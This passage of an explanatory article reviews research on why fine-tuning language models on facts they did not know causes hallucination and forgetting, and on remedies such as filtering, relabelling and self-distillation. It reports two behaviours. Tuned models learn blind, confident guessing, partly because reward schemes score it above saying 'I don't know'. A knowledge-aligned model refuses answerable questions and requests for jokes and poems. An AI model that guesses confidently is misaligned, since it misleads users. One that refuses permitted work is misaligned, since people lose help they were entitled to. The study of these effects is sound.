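This seems at odds with the loss calculation for Benedict, where the unfamiliar example pushed hardest on the weights, but that example also needs the largest change in probability. "Hubbard" has to go from a one in ten thousand chance to being the model's most likely answer, and hardly anything the model learns from other examples will help. Known examples mostly need the same adjustment, giving the stored answer in the expected short form, so learning one probably helps with the rest.

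When training stopped early, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy, because the model had not yet learned enough of them to reduce it. After 50 passes through the data, models trained on the full sets did much worse than models trained on the filtered sets, and the gap widened with the share of Unknown examples. The models trained on filtered sets lost very little accuracy from the long training, so repetition alone doesn't explain the damage, which appeared when the model learned facts it had not known.

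### The fitted line

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs with a linear regression. Let $|D|$ be the size of the training set, and let $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ be the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has fitted, meaning that it now answers them correctly. Then test accuracy, in per cent, is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}.$$

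Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset, so neither can exceed 0.5 in a set split half and half. The fitted line accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy between runs. With 6,142 examples, it implies that accuracy falls by one point for about every 740 new facts learned.

Take the half-and-half set, and suppose that at the early stop the model has fitted 90 per cent of the Known examples and 10 per cent of the Unknown ones. Those are 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, which gives

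$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8.$$

Once the model has fitted everything, both shares are 0.5:

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4.$$

Further training has raised the Known share by only 0.05 but the Unknown share by 0.45, and the second change outweighs the first.

The measured scores for this mix were 43.0 at the early stop and 38.8 at convergence. The linear formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points, close to the measured 4.2, but its predictions for both scores are too low. The assumed 90 and 10 per cent do not explain this, because the formula gives only 40.6 even for a model that has fitted every Known example and no Unknown ones. It is better to use the formula to estimate the direction and rough size of the effect than to predict a particular score.

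The harm also spread to relations absent from the training data. For example, a model that had learned unfamiliar locations became less accurate on questions about who founded an organisation. A separate linear fit for these questions had coefficients of 3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones, so the effect was less than half as strong as for relations in the training data. This effect rules out the simplest explanation, that the model just mixes up new counties with old ones.

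### Which facts make the best examples?

The team then trained on one category at a time, with sets of equal size, and compared the results with those from a set that mixed the categories in their natural proportions. Each cell below shows accuracy at the early stop, followed by accuracy at convergence.

| Training facts | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
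| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The Unknown row shows the extreme case, in which the model was trained only on Unknown facts. It answered 95.6 per cent of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stop, but only 55.8 per cent at convergence. The base model had got these facts right under all ten prompts, and the training set did not contradict any of them. The scores don't show whether the missed facts had left the weights or had only become harder to recall, but a user would get a wrong answer in both cases.

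The facts a model knows best don't make the best fine-tuning examples. Training on HighlyKnown facts gave the highest test score on HighlyKnown facts but left the model about ten points behind on MaybeKnown facts, which accounts for most of its overall deficit. This is probably because some kinds of example leave more to learn than others. For a HighlyKnown fact, the model already gives the right answer nearly all the probability, so the loss is small and the model learns little beyond the format. For an Unknown fact, the model has no stored answer to retrieve. For a MaybeKnown fact, the model splits the probability between the right answer and one or two wrong ones, and training teaches it to choose the right one, which it can then do for facts it wasn't trained on.

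Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted facts differently and found the same pattern in Meta's Llama models. They had each base model complete statements of a fact many times, in 21 wordings, and grouped the facts by the share of correct completions. Each training run used 1,920 facts from one group and went through them once. Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5 per cent after training on facts it had never completed correctly, 57.5 per cent after facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9 per cent after the facts it knew best. Llama 3 70B averaged 40.8, 54.9 and 51.8 per cent after training on the corresponding groups. These averages give equal weight to every level of mastery, so they aren't comparable with the PaLM scores, but the groups rank in the same order.

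They also found that Llama did better with 240 examples than with 1,920, whichever group the facts came from. In the line fitted to the PaLM 2 runs, every extra Known example improves results, but for Llama that stopped being true very early.

Training on MaybeKnown facts can also weaken a model's recall of facts it knew well. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 31 per cent of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3 per cent of the Unknown ones had moved to a better category, although none of these had been in the training set. But 21 per cent of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a worse one. In Llama 3 8B, 8 per cent of the Unknown facts rose and 14 per cent of the HighlyKnown ones fell. Some of this movement is noise, since retesting an unchanged model also shifts some facts between categories. Li and colleagues suggest that the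 models inferred some of the newly answered facts from related ones, but the results would look the same if training had made facts the models already stored easier to recall.

### Stopping early, filtering and relabelling

The experiment suggests two precautions. A developer can stop training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, before the model has learned many of the Unknown examples. Or the developer can test the base model on the training facts and drop the Unknown ones, which makes the length of training matter much less. Early stopping takes less work, but a developer who is also teaching the model to write code or follow a format may need to train past the point where factual accuracy peaks. Filtering avoids this conflict, but it requires generating 170 answers per fact and some way of identifying the facts in the training data.

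Gekhman and colleagues also kept the Unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". With the half-and-half set, the tuned model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions at the early stop and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent at convergence, so the relabelling had removed the later decline. However, the model declined some questions it could have answered, so it gave fewer correct answers in total, about 36 per 100 questions at the early stop compared with 43 with the original labels.

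*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built those models, cites the study in support of its principle that later training should get a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

The effect of Unknown examples also depends on the other examples around them. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining on short biographies and held back the other 1,000, so they knew which facts were new to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about people it knew, except that in one variant all the birth-year questions were about the unfamiliar people. In that variant, accuracy on birth years the model had learned earlier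 was 25.2 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent when all the questions were about familiar people. Accuracy on death years, where the training questions had not changed, was 61.8 per cent, compared with 65.0 per cent.

New birth years did only mild damage until they dominated, as long as some familiar ones stayed in the training set. When Dang and colleagues removed the familiar ones, even a small number of new birth years did serious harm. The fitted line doesn't capture this effect because it uses only shares of the whole dataset. Part of the harm may simply come from lack of practice, since a model trained without familiar birth years doesn't practice recalling the ones it has stored. The order of the examples also mattered. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts first and then on familiar ones, which made up a fifth of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained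 only on familiar facts, and higher than that of a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order.

### Limits of the experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. They argued that because no test fact appears in the training set, facts the model never knew will stay unknown, so a difference in score between two tuned models must come mostly from facts the base model could produce. With ordinary labels, the tuned model also answers every question, so a lost point is normally a false statement and not a refusal. The argument is sound for this set-up, though exact-match scoring also marks down correct answers that are worded differently. It covers only hallucination in the sense of errors on facts the model used to get right. Accuracy reveals little about whether the model has become more willing to guess about things it never knew, since it would have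 got those wrong anyway.

The questions all had the same simple form, and the answers were a few words long. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model writing one can leave out the doubtful ones, which it can't do when it must name a county. Becker and colleagues have since extended the idea to long answers by sorting the individual claims in them, and they report the same effect when they vary only the share of known claims.

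The worst figures also come from training with fifty passes over the data, which few developers would do. Olmo 3's fine-tuning makes two. Training with fewer passes is not necessarily safe, because the number of passes matters less than whether the model learns the new facts. Dang and colleagues saw accuracy halve after three passes, and Ye and colleagues saw differences of 12 points after one. A real training set may also repeat a fact in several examples, which has much the same effect as extra passes.

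The original study used a single model, a limitation that later work has addressed more than any other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the half-and-half experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained no Unknown facts.

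## Why does learning new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

In the fine-tuning experiments on Unknown facts, the model began to get old facts wrong even though no training example contradicted anything it already knew. Researchers have offered three explanations. The model may learn to answer without grounds, new facts may take over storage that old ones were using, or learning a new fact may disturb the stored facts most similar to it.

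### Habit, storage and interference

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for the habit explanation in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a model's weights as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. If the fine-tuning set asks for the genre of Star Wars, and the model already learned "Sci-Fi" in pretraining, it learns to report what it has stored. But if the set also asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and pretraining never covered the answer, "Solo", the model learns to answer even when it has no stored fact to report. Schulman expected small models trained on the answers of larger ones to be affected most.

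Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument as the choice in the Benedict example. The model may memorise the one pair, which Goldberg called "not harmful", though not very useful either, or it may learn the only general lesson available, which is to make things up. Readers of his post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so the model might simply learn that the film is called "Solo". They also pointed out that supervised fine-tuning had made models hallucinate less than the base model in OpenAI's InstructGPT study. That comparison can't refute the argument, because it doesn't separate examples the base model knew from examples it didn't. But the argument shows only that a habit of guessing could form, not how strong it would be.

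According to the storage explanation, if pretraining has filled a model to its limit, the model can only store a new fact by losing an old one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models from scratch on invented biographies and estimating how many bits of fact each one held. The models held at most about 2 bits per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight at 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

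A rough calculation suggests that limited storage is an unlikely cause of the damage in the half-and-half experiment, where a model with 1.5 billion weights lost about 15 points after learning 8,000 new facts. At 2 bits per weight, the model could hold 3 billion bits. If each new fact takes 13.4 bits, the earlier estimate for "Hubbard County", all 8,000 take about 107,000 bits, or less than 0.004 per cent of that. Even a full model would need to lose only about four old facts in every hundred thousand to make room. Storage could explain a loss of 15 in every hundred only if training overwrote far more than necessary.

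Some models do run short of storage. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. During fine-tuning, they penalized changes to its predictions on text it had generated itself, which stood in for its earlier training data. The model still couldn't improve its Spanish without losing English, but a model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could, under the same kind of penalty. Developers do train small models for a very long time, so this limit may matter in practice, but a language takes much more storage than a few thousand facts.

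According to the interference explanation, the amount of free space hardly matters, because a model represents similar things in similar ways. A change to the weights that fixes the answer for one city also shifts the answers for others. Kaplan and colleagues worked out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What the damage should depend on | Which old facts should suffer |
|---|---|---|
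| Habit of guessing | How many training questions the model has no basis for answering | Old facts in general, however the new names look |
| Limited storage | How much new material the model must store | Old facts in general, more of them as the new set grows |
| Interference | How closely the new subjects resemble old ones | Facts about subjects similar to the new ones |

### Bergadena

In the half-and-half experiment, the 15-point fall from the 93 per cent peak happened while the model was learning the Unknown facts and stopped once it had learned them. This timing links the damage to learning new facts, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

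To tell them apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places. They made some names by recombining tokens from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for others. They assigned each place a real country, and the model learned the answers to questions of the form "Which country is Bergadena located in?", in sets of between 1,000 and a million facts.

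The model learned every new fact in both conditions and still answered at least 90 per cent of the familiar training questions. But its score on the held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million recombined names, and by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every size. A random identifier should take roughly as much room to store as a recombined name, so a shortage of space can't explain the difference.

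The habit explanation doesn't predict it either, because both sets had the same proportion of questions whose answers the model had no way of knowing. That explanation could still hold if the model learned to guess only about things called "Loc_" and treated ordinary-looking names as before. Kaplan and colleagues ran a graded version of the test that bears on this possibility, replacing one or two tokens in each recombined name with pieces of random identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the names and those of real cities, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

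| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss increases with how similar the names already were in the base model. A habit of guessing could still explain this if it spread between names according to their similarity, but that would be a version of the interference explanation.

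In tests with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues found that replacing real countries with invented country names or random codes as the answers made almost no difference. With every type of answer, recombined place names led to a loss of 38 to 41 points, and identifiers led to a loss of about 4.

### How a fact about Bergadena reaches Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network can store many pairs in one matrix. Let the vector $k_x$, called the key, stand for the subject $x$, and let $u_y$ stand for the answer $y$. If $a(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory and the score it gives to each possible answer are

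$$W = \sum_{x} u_{a(x)} k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. The keys are not at right angles to one another, so the scores for Milan include a little of what the memory holds about every other place.

One training step on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, with learning rate $\eta$, adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

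to the memory. Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. Multiplying this out for Milan, the score of any answer $y$ changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

The left-hand factor is the size of the push, which is the same for every old place. The right-hand factor is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the push reaches Milan. Suppose, with invented numbers and keys of length 1, that training raises Greece by 3 relative to Italy for Bergadena, and that Italy starts 2 ahead of Greece for Milan. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece rises by 2.1 for Milan, and the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, Greece rises by only 0.15, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

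With thousands of new places spread over many countries, the pushes partly cancel. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all the new places, $m$ the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, and $d$ the number of dimensions. Then

$$\Pr[\text{Milan forgotten}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. More new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate makes forgetting likelier, and a bigger lead makes it less likely.

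This also explains why the decline levels off. Once the model gives Greece nearly all the probability for Bergadena, $u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}$ is close to zero and the pushing stops. It also implies that facts with a narrow lead should be lost first, which fits the half-and-half experiment. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, from 64 to 43 per cent, while accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, measured in the same way, fell by about 13. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, the model kept most of its low score after ordinary fine-tuning but lost about two thirds of it when the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts. None of the three explanations explains this loss, since the model had nothing new to learn.

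The formula is good for predicting which condition does more damage, but not how much. If we treat the similarities in the table as overlaps, a million identifiers give $S \approx 10^6 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$, and 10,000 recombined names give only about 5,000. The identifiers should have done far more harm, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Probably much of the 0.45 comes from a component common to all the model's representations, and the overlap that matters is much smaller. The derivation also treats training as a sum of small independent steps. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) gives evidence that such an approximation can be accurate for short stretches and still fail to predict forgetting over a whole run.

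Kaplan and colleagues found more direct evidence that the new names disturb the old ones. They measured how far the representations of held-out places moved from their starting point in a middle layer of the network, using one minus the cosine similarity. The representations moved by about 5 per cent in the first pass, whichever kind of name the model was learning. The distance then stayed at about 5 per cent when the model was learning identifiers, but rose to about 11 per cent when it was learning recombined names.

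### Attention to the name in the question

Transformers, the usual design for language models, consist mainly of attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately. In their experiment with invented people, Dang and colleagues measured how much attention went to the person's name as the model produced the first token of its answer. As the number of unfamiliar people in the training set rose, attention to the name fell, and so did accuracy on familiar people. A model that attends less to "Darreus Hsiao" and more to "What major did ... study?" can easily give an answer that would fit anyone.

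Dang and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. With the penalty, learning unfamiliar facts reduced accuracy much less on familiar facts of the same type and on real-world facts from Wikidata, which suggests that the change in attention causes some of the errors. Training on familiar people last, which had protected accuracy in their earlier comparison, also brought attention back to the names.

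The damage spread to questions with similar wording. After the model trained on unfamiliar people in one reasoning task, its performance dropped by 16.6 per cent on tasks with nearly the same wording but a different meaning, but by only 6.7 per cent on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This fits the associative-memory account if the key for a fact depends on the whole question, not just the name in it.

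Other evidence suggests that the errors do not originate in attention. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that learned one set of invented people in pretraining and another in fine-tuning. Performance on the first set collapsed within a few hundred steps, but attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention layers reproduced the main results. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training every weight. Attention can still shift when its own weights are frozen, because the model computes it from representations that the feed-forward layers have altered. Disturbed representations may therefore cause wrong answers partly by weakening attention to names.

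### Hidden or erased?

Some of the facts a model stops recalling are still in its weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, with a separate set of possible answers (hometowns, employers and so on) for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from group B's set. Recall of group A fell quickly, before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never appeared in the new training data, so the facts that returned can't have been erased. After that, recall declined slowly.

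Palit and colleagues trace the quick collapse to what the new facts have in common. The questions all have a similar form, so early training pushes every representation in the same direction, towards the half of the answers now in use. This hides the facts about group A but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. As the model learns which answer belongs to which new person, the shared push starts to hinder that learning, and training partly reverses it. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, as old representations drift towards the answers of the new facts they most resemble, which is the kind of interference Kaplan and colleagues describe.

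Real models behave less neatly. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people, its recall of old facts fell and partly recovered in the same way. When they used real products whose makers the model didn't know, recall never recovered. They think this is because the type of product hints at the maker, so the shared push stays useful and training doesn't undo it. They then subtracted the dominant direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, though recall of the new ones fell somewhat. Subtracting a random direction of the same size restored nothing. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also interprets forgetting as lost access, though its evidence is more indirect.

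It is unclear how far this applies to the 15-point loss in accuracy. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, further training did not restore the lost accuracy, though they accept that some of the loss may be failed recall. Whether a fact is lost or only hidden matters because a developer may be able to recover a hidden fact without teaching it again.

### Keeping the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies, one for developers who don't need the new facts and one for those who do. The scores below are percentages for the 1.5-billion-weight model in the half-and-half experiment.

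| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in the set | not applicable | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protects the old facts because the model learns almost none of the new ones. It still learns the question format, answering 94.6 per cent of the familiar training questions. In the larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this restriction was not enough, and the old facts were protected only when Kaplan and colleagues trained just one of the several weight matrices in each attention layer.

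Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts. The developer first trains the model for one pass on familiar facts, so that it picks up the question format, and keeps a frozen copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on the full set with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this addition, accuracy on the old facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15.

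The model can still learn new facts under a penalty on change. With $\lambda = 1$, the training example is strong enough to make "Greece" the top answer for Bergadena, and the penalty mostly preserves the order of the other likely answers. In a test on 10,000 recombined names, penalising changes to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens limited the loss to about 3 points, as the full penalty did. Penalising changes to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

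Limiting how far the weights can move works less well. The best such method Kaplan and colleagues tried was LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. It ended at 83.4 per cent on the old facts. This fits the associative-memory account, in which a small change to the weights can do a lot of damage if it changes the scores of competing answers.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was one of Schulman's examples of data likely to teach a smaller model to hallucinate. Its facts are scattered through recipes, summaries and explanations, so they had another language model pick out the facts and write test questions about them. They held out 229 questions on well-known facts.

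After five passes of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 79.5 per cent, 7.4 points below the highest score in any run. Accuracy ended 1.7 points below that peak with self-distillation and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training. Another language model also compared each model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. It chose the base model's answer in 38.8 per cent of cases, compared with 50.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3 per cent after self-distillation and 47.2 per cent after attention-only training. Self-distillation's 1.8-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may be noise, because repeated tests of the same base model differed by up to 2 points.

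The damage in this more realistic test was modest. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model 2.6 points below its starting score, or about six questions out of 229. It also produced the highest score, 86.9 per cent, after three passes, so a developer who stopped there would have lost nothing on this measure.

### Guesses about facts the model never had

None of this shows whether fine-tuning also teaches a model to guess about things it never knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested that directly with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They graded questions by how badly the base model did on them, then varied only the answers attached to the unfamiliar training questions.

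Their hypothesis was that a model can lower its loss on questions it can't answer by learning one "blind guess" for all of them. The best blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, y_i),$$

a single spread of probabilities that ignores the question and fits the unfamiliar training answers as well as possible. For supervised fine-tuning, this is just how often each answer occurs among them.

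Kang and colleagues tuned a model on MMLU questions, where every answer is a letter from A to D, and made half the answers to the unfamiliar questions B and half C. A model that always gives B and C a probability of one half each has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on these unfamiliar questions, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for an even spread over four letters. On new questions, the tuned model favoured the right letter when the material was familiar, but its probabilities moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. Another model, tuned with the unfamiliar answers spread evenly over the four letters, moved towards a quarter for each letter.

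On TriviaQA, a model trained on the true answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced those training answers with "I don't know", the model increasingly declined to answer instead. In a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random. That model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the effect depended on which training questions were paired with "I don't know".

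Rewards had a similar effect. In one version of the MMLU test, a right answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or a refusal lost 3. A blind guess among four letters was worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than the $-3$ for refusing, so the model learned to guess. When refusing carried no penalty, it learned to refuse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that alignment tuning in general rewards confident guessing if "I don't know" scores no better than an error.

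Schulman was therefore right about facts a model never had, but interference better explains errors on facts it used to get right. The two findings are compatible because the same model can misplace Milan after learning about Bergadena and also name a plausible county for a hamlet that wasn't in its training data. Memorising individual answers is what disturbs the old facts, so Goldberg was wrong to treat it as harmless and only the general lesson as dangerous.

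The two problems can also appear at different times. A model can learn to guess blindly in the first few passes, when it has learned few of the Unknown facts, because guessing doesn't require memorising anything. Stopping training early protects what the model knew before but may leave it just as ready to guess. Self-distillation may have the same weakness, since a teacher trained only on questions it can answer hasn't been trained to decline. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" deals with both problems, because the model has no new facts to store and learns to refuse instead of guessing blindly.

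## Can tuning teach a model to keep to what it knows?

Relabelling unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" works well when each answer is a single fact, but most fine-tuning answers are longer. If a reply about dark matter contains eight factual claims and the base model knows seven of them, replacing the reply with a refusal discards those seven too. Becker and colleagues therefore cut each training answer back to the claims that the base model already knows, a method they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. It adds no facts and is meant to stop the model from guessing about things it never knew.

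### Deciding what the base model knows

A training example is aligned if the base model already knows every claim that the answer adds to the prompt. Nobody can directly observe what the model knows, so every method needs a proxy for it. Becker and colleagues compared two existing methods, FLAME and uncertainty filtering, with two of their own.

| Method | Text it starts from | When a claim counts as known |
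|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own answer | Always, because the base model wrote it |
| Uncertainty filtering (UNIT) | The original training answer | The base model gives it a high enough probability in context |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own answer, expanded in a second attempt | The base model wrote it and Wikipedia supports it |
| Recall Rewrite | The original training answer | The base model gives it consistently when questioned |

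FLAME assumes a base model won't write what it doesn't know. But if the model places Benedict in Louisiana, that guess will enter its training set and tuning will reinforce it. FLAME also leaves out any claim that the model knows but didn't write. Evidence Rewrite catches the false claims, though a guess that happens to be correct still passes. Uncertainty filtering takes little compute because it needs only token probabilities, but these depend on a claim's wording and position as well as on whether the model knows it.

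### Ten answers about dark matter

Recall Rewrite uses a second language model, GPT-5 mini, as an examiner. The examiner splits a training answer into claims and leaves alone those that need no stored facts, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The examiner then judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$, the claim counts as known when

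$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

At least two of the five questions must produce a supporting answer, in case one of the questions gives the answer away. Up to two may produce a contradicting answer, because some questions are vague and have several right answers.

One training answer described dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. When questioned, the base version of Qwen 3 4B gave 27 per cent all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. None of the five questions produced support for the claim and all five produced contradictions, so it failed both conditions. The examiner deleted the figure and kept the rest of the answer. The deleted figure is correct, but the model would have had to learn it as a new fact.

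The rule can also reject a claim that the model knows. Another training answer said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the model's ten answers gave the right year, and seven supported the whole claim. But the questions also asked for the city, and the claim failed because three answers named the wrong one (Lwów, Kraków and Lublin). Such cases are fairly rare. About 5 per cent of the 8,199 deleted claims had support from at least six of the ten answers. A further 19 per cent had no contradicting answer and failed only for lack of support.

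About 79 per cent of the claims that needed stored facts passed. When too little of an answer was left, the examiner replaced it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." It did this for 302 of 3,467 examples, and some of these replacements made little sense. In one prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, and asked whether they had eaten pizza. The examiner replaced the answer with a refusal even though every claim in it had passed. Nearly a third of the refusals replaced answers containing code.

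Becker and colleagues consider the pipeline too expensive for large training sets, but they paid about $44 in fees for the whole set. At that rate, the two million examples in an Olmo 3 fine-tuning set would cost roughly $25,000, or more if those answers are longer.

### Fewer false claims and far more refusals

They then tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the training set and asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people. Another language model checked every claim against Wikipedia. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

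| Tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 per cent | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 per cent | about 9,800 |
| Uncertainty filtering | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 per cent | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 per cent | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 per cent | about 2,000 |

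Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims, but also half of the true ones. Uncertainty filtering reduced false claims much less, but kept almost all of the true ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a false claim would do to the reader. FLAME did not help, presumably because its training set included claims the base model had made up.

A model can raise its share of supported claims just by avoiding difficult subjects, and this accounts for more than half of Recall Rewrite's gain. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the ordinarily tuned model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, or about 49 per cent true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56 per cent true. About 12 points of the 20-point rise in the table therefore come from declining to write about obscure people, and about 8 come from writing more accurately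 about the others.

The model's refusals were mostly justified. For 224 of the 252 people it refused to describe, fewer than 40 per cent of the ordinary model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one refusal, about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, replaced a mostly correct biography. On a second test, which asked about 500 subjects of many kinds, the model refused 55 times, and 8 of those refusals replaced mostly correct answers. For example, it refused to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although the ordinary model made 21 claims about it, all correct.

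The model also refused more often on other kinds of question. Becker and colleagues tested the models on equal numbers of questions about made-up and real concepts. After Recall Rewrite, the model refused 66 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 44 per cent. The published precision figures imply that it also wrongly refused about 27 per cent of the answerable ones, up from about 12 per cent. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for things such as jokes and poems, which need hardly any facts. Its training set had contained refusals to similar requests.

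When the model does guess, its guesses are no better than before. For example, it described Glaceon, a creature from the Pokémon games, as having wings and a triangular tail. Glaceon has no wings, and 15 of the 22 claims in the answer were false.

### What the refusals in the training set do

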